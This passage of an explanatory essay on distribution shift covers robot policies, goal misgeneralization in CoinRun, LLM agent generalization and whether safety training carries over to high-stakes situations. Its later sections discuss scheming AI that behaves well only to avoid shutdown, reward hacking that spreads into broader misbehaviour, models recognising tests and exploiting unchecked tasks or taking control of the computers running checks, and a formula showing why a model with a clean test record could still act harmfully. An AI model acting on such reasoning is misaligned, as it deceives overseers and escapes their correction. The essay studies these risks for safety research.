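The result is strong evidence that robot pretraining can help, but weaker evidence about effective robustness, because Lee and colleagues don't report how often the unpretrained version succeeds on unaltered scenes. The benefit also had limits in their real-robot test. With a different main camera, the pretrained TBD-VLA loaded the toaster in 19 of 20 attempts but failed every attempt to move the liquid.

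Lin, Du and colleagues tested robot pretraining under image noise, again starting every policy from a pretrained vision-language model. They compared four versions of their policy on pressing a named button and placing a drink in a named position. One version had no robot pretraining. The other three were pretrained on short recordings with images, the same recordings with the images removed, or both. The table shows the results with and without noise, as percentages combined across the two tasks.

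| Robot pretraining | Clean images | Noisy images | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| With images | 52.5 | 42.5 | 10.0 |
| Without images | 90.0 | 67.5 | 22.5 |
| Both | 82.5 | 70.0 | 12.5 |

With pretraining, success on noisy images rises from 27.5% to between 42.5% and 70%, but the clean scores show that much of the gain is general skill. Pretraining without images added 40 points on both clean and noisy images, so the loss from noise stayed the same. The two versions pretrained with images lost less to noise. These differences are uncertain because each figure comes from only 40 attempts, and one policy even placed the drink more often with noise than without it.

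### Is fine-tuning to blame?

Narrow fine-tuning is a plausible cause of poor generalization in robot policies, because fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet removed much of its robustness, partly by distorting its pretrained features. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, found signs of the same distortion in robot policies. After robot training, the image features of OpenVLA and π0 separated everyday objects less cleanly than before.

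To try to prevent this, they kept a frozen copy of the image network beside the one that robot training changes, wrote robot commands as ordinary digits so that the model could reuse what it knew about text, and mixed questions about pictures into the training data. Together, these measures raised OpenVLA's success under varied backgrounds, lighting and camera positions from 52.4% to 76.6%. Its success under ordinary conditions rose even more, from 35.0% to 78.5%. For π0, both figures rose by about 7 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better policy overall.

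The frozen copy allows a fairer comparison because adding it to a model that already had the other two measures barely changed ordinary success, from 78.2% to 78.5%. Success under varied conditions rose from 73.1% to 76.6%. Preserving pretrained features seems to add some robustness of its own, though only 3.5 points in this case.

Xu and colleagues blame the action expert instead. Developers usually attach it with random weights, so it has to learn everything from robot data. A recording may contain hundreds of images but only one instruction, so the new network quickly learns to act on the images alone. Its training signal also flows back into the vision-language model and damages what that model knew about language. To avoid this, they split the policy into two factors by Bayes' rule:

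π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π_p(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

The first factor is the probability of an action a given only the images v, and the second is how well the instruction ℓ fits that action. Training starts with the action expert, which learns from images and actions without instructions while the vision-language model stays frozen. The instructions are then added and the whole model is trained together.

On a simulated task of picking up a named object, this raised success from 56% to 84% on unseen objects, from 34% to 58% on unseen objects in unseen surroundings, and from 88% to 98% on familiar objects. The gain in percentage points was larger for unseen objects than for familiar ones, but the odds of success rose more for familiar objects (almost sevenfold) than for unseen ones (about fourfold). As with Grover and colleagues' results, a generally better policy could account for much of the improvement.

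The two proposed fixes for policies that ignore instructions are nearly opposites. Xu and colleagues hide the words at first, while Lin, Du and colleagues hide the images. Both groups report gains, and Lin, Du and colleagues got better results from recordings without images than from the same recordings with them. Both methods keep the policy from learning to move and learning to ignore language from the same lopsided examples. Testing both on the same model would show whether it matters which input comes first.

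If the examples are biased, preserving pretrained features should not be enough, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found with image classifiers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, built such a bias into LIBERO. In training, they showed one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right, then swapped the sides in testing. An ordinary VLA model never completed the task it was instructed to do. The robot still moved competently, but it scored 0.73 out of 1 for carrying out the task that had been paired with the camera angle in training.

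To fix this, Kim and colleagues train a separate network to learn which features of a recording to ignore. They train it on versions of the same clip with the viewpoint, surroundings or image quality altered, and it learns to give all the versions similar vectors. The policy then predicts the vector of what should happen next and bases its commands on that prediction. With this training, success after the swap rose from zero to 0.58, and the score for doing the wrong task fell to 0.05.

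The same method also improved robustness on LIBERO-Plus. Averaged over changes in camera, lighting, background and noise, a policy trained with it succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for a policy with the same architecture that was trained on the same altered recordings without this method. Ordinary skill can't explain the gain, because the two policies had almost identical success rates on unaltered scenes (81.6% and 82.0%). In this case, varied data alone was therefore not enough, and changing what the policy had to predict from it raised the success rate by 31 points. But Kim and colleagues had to decide in advance which kinds of change were irrelevant, and they chose ones much like those in the test.

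## Do language-model agents keep their trained behavior in new settings?

Language-model agents usually keep some of their skill in new settings, but good conduct learned in one setting doesn't reliably carry over to another. A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by calling software tools or browsing web pages. Under distribution shift, an agent can lose the ability to act well, or keep that ability but use it for the wrong aim. The robot policy that carried out the wrong task after the camera views were swapped still moved competently, so its aim had failed more than its ability. Classification accuracy and effective robustness measure only ability.

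### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the difference with small networks trained by reinforcement learning (RL). In one test, they trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of all 100,000 training levels. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin.

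This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities under the shift but acts as if it had a different goal from the one training rewarded. The reward was correct, but "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor the second over the first.

A success rate can overstate how well an agent pursues its intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, only slightly above the study's baseline of 55.5%. An agent can hit the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, confirmed this by making the coin invisible, which barely changed the agent's reward.

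Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. For a path τ that the agent took, they compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R η(R) · p(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d η(d) · p(τ | d)

The term p_agent averages over possible goals R, and p_device averages over fixed rules d that turn what the agent sees into a move without any goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. If the reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid maze, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for a path to the goal's former location and 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. In larger environments, the sums quickly become too hard to compute.

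An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that simply fails. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly, even though it could observe its negative rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a better understanding of its environment could make such a system more harmful, because it would plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

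### How much variety corrects the aim?

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. The original levels had varied layouts and enemies, which taught the agent to play well, but they did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level.

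Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small region near the corner during training didn't fix this. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, an agent was rewarded in training for reaching a yellow line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. To prevent such errors with varied data, developers have to anticipate which features that occur together in training will later occur separately. Shah and colleagues consider this a core difficulty.

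CoinRun agents had no broad pretraining, so they could learn about coins only from the game. A pretrained language model already has a concept of a coin, and a user can tell it in words to collect one. We therefore can't estimate from the game results how often a pretrained system would make the same mistake.

Pretraining doesn't rule out the mistake, though. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the model was supposed to request their values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" Gopher learned this behavior from the prompt, not from training. Shah and colleagues also note that they designed many of the paper's examples to produce the failure, so those examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

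### Skill in unfamiliar environments

Agents trained in one environment improve much less in others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train language models in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. The environments were online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid (BabyAI). The table gives a 7-billion-parameter model's scores out of 100.

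| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 in the others. The gains carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

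In one exception, practice with a search engine helped with shopping, which also requires good search queries. In another, training in BabyAI cut the shopping score by almost two-thirds. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on the list. This is a failure of ability, but its cause resembles that of the CoinRun failure, since a feature that never varied in training was missing in the test. Training on a mixture of all five environments gave good results in each, but left no unfamiliar environment in which to test the agent.

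In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four environments lowered its success in the others more often than it raised it. Training on WebShop, for example, reduced its success in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%. Part of the disagreement with Xi and colleagues may arise because Liu and colleagues had already given their model some practice in WebShop, so later training elsewhere could erase what it had just learned.

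They also tried adding irrelevant text to what the agent reads in training, such as a remark that the wall is blue. In their published scores, this raised total success in the other environments by 6% to 33%, depending on the model and the training environment. For example, success in ALFWorld after WebShop training rose from 10.8% to 17.8%, still below the original 25.8%. The extra text reduced the losses in most cases but slightly lowered some scores on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle.

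### More environments or more tasks?

With enough training data, adding new tools helps more than adding tasks for the same tools. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) generated 64 artificial apps with over 10,000 functions that an agent can call. They trained 849 models to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts and tested them on other apps. With up to about 500 training tasks, models did best when all the tasks came from eight apps. With about 4,000 or more, models did clearly better when the tasks came from all 64.

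They summarize the pattern in a formula for a model's score, scaled so that 0 is its score before this training and 1 is the best result any of the models reached:

score ≈ σ(c₀ + c₁ · log₂(A · S · D)) · σ(b₀ + b₁ · log₂ T)^ν

Here A is the number of apps, S the number of different databases per task, D the amount of distracting data, and T the number of tasks per app. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first factor is a ceiling set by variety and complexity, which more tasks per app can't raise, and the second is how close the model gets to that ceiling. When Szot and colleagues used the formula to predict their largest training runs, the average error was 0.03, versus 0.17 for a formula that counted only tasks.

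The models' success rates also show how much they could do before this training. The middle rows of the table compare two training sets of 32,768 tasks each. The more varied set has twice as many apps, more databases per task and more distracting data. AppWorld and ASTRA-Bench are tests with unfamiliar tools. The columns give model size in billions of parameters, and all results are percentages.

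| Training | AppWorld, 4 | AppWorld, 9 | AppWorld, 27 | ASTRA-Bench, 4 | ASTRA-Bench, 9 | ASTRA-Bench, 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 26.4 | 61.5 | 57.4 | 71.8 | 80.2 |
| Less varied | 38.4 | 53.0 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| More varied | 45.0 | 56.2 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 75.5 | 79.3 |
| All 458,752 tasks | 66.4 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 82.3 |

At a fixed number of tasks, variety added 6.6 points on AppWorld for the smallest model and 0.3 for the largest. The largest model did better on AppWorld with no added training than the smaller ones did after training on either set of 32,768 tasks. Training on either set made the largest model slightly worse on ASTRA-Bench. The starting model therefore matters a great deal, although the comparison doesn't separate the effects of its pretraining and its size.

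Other groups also report gains from more environments. In *Agent-World* (2026), going from none to 1,978 training environments raised the average score on four tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. In *ToolVerse* (2026), going from 100 to 422 environments raised scores on two outside benchmarks by 2.5 and 5 points. *RLVE* (2025) tested models on 50 held-out environments and found steady gains as the number of training environments grew. Each RLVE environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data in any one of them can't explain the gains.

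### What pretraining has to supply

To measure the role of pretraining directly, researchers have to control its contents. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did so with small models and artificial arithmetic problems. Problems with the same structure could have different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 steps in one setting, but only the simplest, two-step problems in the other. RL then used both settings equally, with problems of every length.

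When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the models to solve problems in it. With 1%, they learned to solve even 20-step problems. This is likely because RL can strengthen only what a model sometimes gets right. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with an agent in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Its success rate stayed near zero through extensive RL unless they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations.

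That fine-tuning, which also included ALFWorld and WebShop, reduced how much later training eroded skill in the environments it covered. After RL on Sokoban, success in WebShop fell by 11% of its starting value, compared with 56% without the fine-tuning. But skill in Sokoban, which was not in the fine-tuning data, became easier to lose. After RL on WebShop, success in Sokoban fell by 36% with the fine-tuning and rose by 2% without it. Broad early training seems to protect the skills it covers, but possibly makes others easier to lose.

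### Good behavior in chat, bad behavior in agent tasks

Safety training can improve a model's conduct in conversation without improving its conduct as an agent. The best-known evidence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). The experiment had three stages:

1. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or through further training on documents that described the cheats.
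2. They used RL to train the model on programming tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users.
3. They gave the model standard safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer, using chat-style prompts.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the outcome as alignment in chat tests but not in agent tasks. More varied safety training reduced the misbehavior, as did preventing the cheating or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, so that it would not associate cheating with bad intentions.

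The first part of this result may depend on the model. Researchers who tried to reproduce it with openly available models mostly found low and inconsistent rates of misbehavior outside the programming tasks. But the gap between chat and agent tasks fits other evidence. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can make a model look well behaved in standard tests, but the misbehavior returns when a test contains cues from the training that caused it. In Anthropic's experiment, the model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which are closer to agent work than to conversation.

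Chat tests and agent tasks differ in many ways besides tool use. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reduces these differences by using the same prompts and rules for a money transfer in two conditions, with tools that work in only one. This design can separate the effect of being able to act from the effect of an unfamiliar task.

Safe behavior may also be harder to generalize than skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher in drone navigation and office software. Both groups imitated their teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the models with safe teachers did considerably worse than the others on new tasks.

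Making an agent more capable can make it behave worse. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five models with harmless add-on skills. On one benchmark, the skills raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points but also raised the rate of unsafe actions by 9 to 21 points. When the researchers repeated 151 violation-free runs with the skills, 50 contained a violation.

### Evidence that good conduct can transfer

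Safety training can improve models' conduct in agent tasks even when it includes only conversations. *SIGMA* (2026) trained models on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas, guided by a written specification of good behavior, and their conduct improved in multi-step agent tests. One of the two rewards it used, when applied alone, reduced harmful behavior on one agent test but had no effect on another, so improvement on one test doesn't guarantee improvement on the next. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone.

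*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) found a similar effect across topics. Fine-tuning a model on examples of good conduct that left out some categories of harm made it safer in those categories too. The starting model had been trained only to be helpful, so it had more room to improve than a typical deployed model.

Safety gains can also survive later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models kept 84% of the gain from safety training after further training to be more helpful, as measured on 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. This doesn't settle whether the safe behavior would transfer to a different kind of task. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) finds that earlier safety training can make harmful behavior during RL more or less likely,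 depending on how the environment is designed.

Passing a known test is limited evidence that a model will behave well in new settings. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its original tests of whether models would resort to blackmail, but a broader search through simulated deployments still found concerning behavior.

### How close is the parallel with image models?

The CoinRun result closely parallels those for image models. The right-hand end of the level was a spurious feature, and a few levels that broke its link with the coin helped more than thousands that preserved it. Similarly, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' 64 edited portraits worked better than the full set of celebrity photographs. In both cases, the variety had to be in the data used to train the model on the task, and it had to separate the right cue from the wrong one.

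The comparison between CLIP and safety training is only an analogy. CLIP needed training on drawings to recognize them well, but a model that behaves well in chat and badly in agent tasks may already be able to behave well in both. Its problem looks more like that of the models trained on sketches of only some classes, which learned a false rule about the rest. More varied safety training might correct such a rule. But if the added examples include tasks like those in the test, the model may do better because it was trained on similar tasks, just as CLIP did well on drawings largely because it was trained on drawings.

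The measurements aren't comparable either. These studies report how often models misbehave, but they have no baseline that predicts a model's rate of misbehavior in a new setting from its rate in a familiar one, so no one can calculate the effective robustness of a model's behavior from their results.

An agent can also behave well in a test for more than one reason. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that behave identically throughout training. One has the intended goal, while the other has a different goal and behaves well only because it knows its developers would otherwise shut it down. There is no similar reason to doubt an image classifier that labels a sketch correctly.

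## Does broad pretraining cover what makes a decisive situation new?

Broad pretraining covers nearly every topic a decisive situation would involve, but it probably leaves out some of the facts that would make the situation decisive. It also doesn't determine how a model will act. Web text includes many accounts of coups, embezzlers, double agents, and people who stayed loyal when they could have got away with betrayal. But developers have never observed a model facing a harmful option that would succeed and that nobody could undo. Researchers disagree about how much these accounts can make up for the lack of such observations.

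### The hopeful argument

The case for optimism runs roughly as follows:

1. Effective robustness comes mainly from coverage, meaning that the training data included examples similar to the shifted ones.
2. Web text covers power, secrecy, betrayal and loyalty in great detail.
3. A decisive situation is a new combination of these familiar features.
4. Models handle new combinations of familiar features about as well as familiar combinations.
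5. A model's behavior in a decisive situation should therefore resemble the behavior that developers have already seen.

Several researchers share this optimism, though they may not accept every premise. In the essay "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replies that he is much more pessimistic. Beren Millidge argues that alignment, the tendency of an AI system to act as its developers intend, is likely to generalize further than the system's capabilities.

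Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are among the best-known doubters. In a passage quoted in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, they predict that a superintelligent system would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would have more options than earlier systems.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote that essay and *Giving AIs safe motivations*, takes a middle position. He describes two ways good behavior could fail to carry over to dangerous inputs. A system might be scheming, that is, behaving well in tests so it can seize power later. Or it might have no such plan but behave differently because of something in the new situation. The hopeful argument addresses only the second danger, because a schemer's good behavior in tests is no evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

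### Does robustness come from coverage?

The evidence from images and robots mostly supports the first premise. CLIP recognized fewer than half as many renditions when trained only on photographs, and a robot policy pretrained on recordings from many laboratories performed far better when the camera was moved. The cause of CLIP's gains on unusual photographs is less certain.

This support is a problem for the optimist's case because it gives little reason to expect success on inputs missing from the training data. A general resistance to distribution shift would have helped in decisive situations even if the training data contained nothing like them.

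Carlsmith compares a network picking a photograph of a cat from a set of pictures with an AI system picking an action that fits its instructions from a set of options. He suspects that networks can learn the first task well enough to handle unfamiliar pictures, and he sees no clear reason why the second should be harder in principle, once scheming and faulty training data are set aside. He says he isn't an expert on the image evidence. That evidence is less encouraging than his comparison suggests, because success on unfamiliar pictures depended heavily on which pictures were in the training data.

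Still, incomplete coverage can help. Training CLIP on other styles improved its accuracy on sketches even when it had seen no sketches, but barely helped with doodles. Anyone who expects broad pretraining to help in decisive situations therefore needs a reason to think those situations are more like the sketches than the doodles.

### Real success

In training and testing, a harmful option fails, does limited damage, or exists only in a simulation, but in a decisive situation it would work. Carlsmith worries that better opportunities to gain power would increase the incentive to take them, much as power can corrupt people. He also worries that a wider range of options could expose weaknesses in how a system rejects harmful ones.

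However, a situation where a harmful choice could succeed need not look new to the system. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 similar tasks a day, and its developers choose 100 at random for close checking and further training. A harmful choice on one of the other 9,900 might succeed, but nothing in the agent's input distinguishes those tasks from the 100. Carlsmith points out that the dangerous inputs then come from the same distribution as the training data. With no distribution shift, training on the checked tasks directly covers the unchecked ones.

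This reply is strong for ordinary work but weaker for a decisive situation, because an opportunity large enough that taking it would be irreversible would often look unusual. For example, an agent that could take control of the computers running the checks would probably see evidence that it could. The reply also fails if the agent can work out which tasks nobody will check.

### Real absence of oversight

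Web text contains many stories about people who act in secret, but a model's own training can't reward an unobserved action, because some person or program has to evaluate an action before training can reinforce it. Every rewarded action in training therefore occurs under some form of oversight, just as every coin in the original CoinRun levels was at the right-hand end.

Developers can weaken the link by making a system believe that nobody is watching when somebody is. Carlsmith calls such a staged opportunity a "fake rogue option". If these tests always worked, they could solve much of the problem by themselves, because developers could safely see how the system acts on inputs that appear dangerous. He doubts that they will always work, since a system more capable than its testers may recognize the fake and wait for a real opportunity. Some opportunities are also much harder to fake than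 to recognize. To fake one that depends on a major new technology, developers would need a convincing imitation of that technology and its effects.

Instead of staging a scene, researchers might change a model's beliefs directly. Carlsmith likens this to inducing a convincing hallucination. But he doesn't think developers can count on fake options to get around the problem.

### Greater ability than any tested system

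A more capable system could find options that no earlier system had. Soares makes this point in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. In response to the claim that developers can rely on methods that treat a model as a black box, he imagines someone who has bred squirrels to reproduce well and sees them doing so. The squirrels' success is no evidence about whether they would use birth control if they could invent it.

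The analogy has a weakness, because squirrels have no concept of the breeder's aim, while a language model learns early in training what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, which later training can build on. Carlsmith makes a similar point about evolution, which could not make people value reproductive fitness directly because they had no concept of it until recently. He thinks early exposure to human concepts makes those concepts more likely to shape a model's motives, though a model can know what honesty means without valuing it.

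Developers could also avoid increasing a system's abilities at the same time as they give it new opportunities. Carlsmith recommends that they raise its capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more access. He compares this to giving a kind person a chance to steal your money, where it is easier to trust them if you haven't just given them a drug that transforms their intelligence. Separating the two changes would make the shift smaller, but developers would need to know which options are dangerous, and the system may be better than they are at finding them.

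### Familiar parts in a new combination

Carlsmith also describes a case where a new combination seems easy to handle. An AI system has access to a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Developers train it not to press the button, but never let it talk to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict whether it will press the button when it first meets one, they can keep fans of other teams, such as the Jets and the Patriots, out of training too, then test whether the system leaves the button alone with each new group. If it does, and isn't trying to mislead them, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

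A developer making this argument would rely on the premise that models handle new combinations well. The evidence for it includes CLIP, which often found the right picture for a caption whose objects had never appeared together in training. But CLIP did worse with new pairings of object and drawing style, and having real power might resemble a new style more than an extra object. For example, if an agent's action can't be undone, the consequences of lying, asking permission and being caught all change.

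Carlsmith acknowledges a similar limit. The example works because the shift from Jets fans to Dolphins fans closely resembles other shifts that developers can study. The shift from safe to dangerous inputs may not closely resemble any shift that developers can study using only safe inputs.

### Knowing what loyalty means

Even if pretraining covered everything that makes a decisive situation new, it wouldn't determine how the model acts. The web describes both loyal and treacherous officials, and a model that learns to predict this text learns how each would act. This helps it recognize a chance for betrayal, but whether it takes that chance depends heavily on later training, which covers far fewer situations than the web.

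The hopeful argument therefore draws a conclusion about which action a model will choose from premises about effective robustness, which measures only ability. A system with a false belief about how a computer network works will often discover the error when its plan fails, but a system that has the wrong goal may get no such correction, because its plan can work perfectly.

The results on fine-tuning add to the worry. Pretraining helped image models extrapolate to new conditions but did not correct for a bias in the fine-tuning data, and an agent safety-trained on chat prompts still misbehaved in agent tasks. Partial exposure can also teach a shortcut, as it did when CLIP trained on sketches of only some classes. If every high-stakes example in safety training mentions a supervisor, a model could learn to be careful when a supervisor is mentioned rather than when the stakes are high.

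*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, proposes widening the set of situations in alignment training so that fewer later situations are far outside it. Developers would use theory and experiments to choose which situations to add. The post uses vision as an analogy. The added situations would have to be ones where the right rule and the wrong one lead to different behavior, as with the moved coins in CoinRun.

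A rule that is slightly wrong may still be safe enough. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that values "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Two honest people might also disagree about strange hypothetical cases, and we could still trust both of them in most unusual situations. Safety depends on whether the difference appears in the dangerous situations that the system actually meets, and whether it then leads to a grab for power or just to odd behavior.

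Carlsmith adds that a system can reject harmful options with a less accurate concept than it would need to maximize something. A roughly correct concept of a cat is enough to recognize an unfamiliar cat, but producing the most catlike image possible would exaggerate any flaw in the concept. Similarly, a system that only filters out dishonest actions can rely on a less accurate concept of honesty than one that searches for the most honest action. This is a plausible reason to hope, but he presents it as an intuition and asks for more rigorous arguments on both sides.

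### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text can also describe how AI systems behave, so developers could try to include descriptions of the behavior they want. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing 6.9-billion-parameter language models that differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI.

The models first trained on 500 billion tokens (words and word pieces) of web text, then went through midtraining, a shorter stage with 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model trained on ordinary text. For another, the team removed most discussion of AI using a list of terms that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. AI systems facing high-stakes choices acted well in one model's synthetic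 documents and badly in the other's.

To measure the effect, the team used 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one question, the model has to design its successor. The aligned action is to follow the developers' specification, and the misaligned action is to make the successor loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. For each of 2,671 questions, the team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar scenarios. It held out the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

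| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus AI acting badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus AI acting well | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect, including on the held-out questions, and worked better than removing discussion of AI. This is the best evidence for coverage by design, because changing only the text about AI changed the models' choices. It also counts against the idea that more coverage is always better, because ordinary web text about AI seems to have made the models' choices worse.

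Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect only a weak preference between the actions, not a tendency to betray its developers. The bad examples raised the rate to 51%, which is still close to chance. The 9% is much harder to explain without a real preference for the aligned option.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same later training, on 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, versus 9% for the model trained on good examples. In this comparison, the model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. The team suggests that seeing bad behavior early may make that behavior easier for later training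 to target.

Good examples also worked when the team added them late. After later training, a model that had seen the examples throughout its earlier training made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that had seen them only in the last 1% of its earlier training. Training on the examples lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 points.

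The study's limits matter a great deal for decisive situations. Each test was a single question with two written options, and the models were too small for realistic tasks with tools. The later training did not include reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by AI. The team trained each version only once. In another test, the added documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave more broadly.

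The matching documents also resemble the semantic duplicates that inflate scores on other benchmarks. The held-out questions reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they have the same format and concern the same kinds of choice. A model could learn that the AI in such a scenario picks the responsible option, yet act no more responsibly itself when it has real tools.

OpenAI's later paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives this concern some support. Adding documents during midtraining affected a model's choices on tests close to those documents. The effect disappeared on more realistic chat and agent tests, where training on aligned documents gave about the same scores as training on misaligned ones. OpenAI presents this as an early result for one model and remains hopeful about other versions of the method.

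### When a model suspects a test

Developers may have seen a model's behavior mostly in situations that it took for possible tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

This matters for the hopeful argument because a sign of being tested could act as a spurious feature. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its behavior in tests won't predict what it does when it suspects nothing. Covering more topics wouldn't help if every example carried the same sign. The 96% doesn't show that this happens, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway.

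A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Imagine a system that would gain G from a harmful action if it succeeds and lose L if somebody catches it. Let q be the probability it gives to being tested or watched, and let D be its aversion to the action itself, whether or not anybody finds out. It acts if

(1 − q) · G − q · L > D

Suppose G = 4 and L = 1. At q = 0.9 the left side is −0.5, so a system with no aversion (D = 0) and one with a strong aversion (D = 5) both decline. At q = 0.1 the left side is 3.5, so the system with no aversion acts while the other still declines. The two systems therefore behave the same in tests where q is always high. Real models may not weigh their options this way, but the example shows why a system with an excellent test record could still behave very differently later.

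The evidence on whether suspicion changes behavior is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test environment that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

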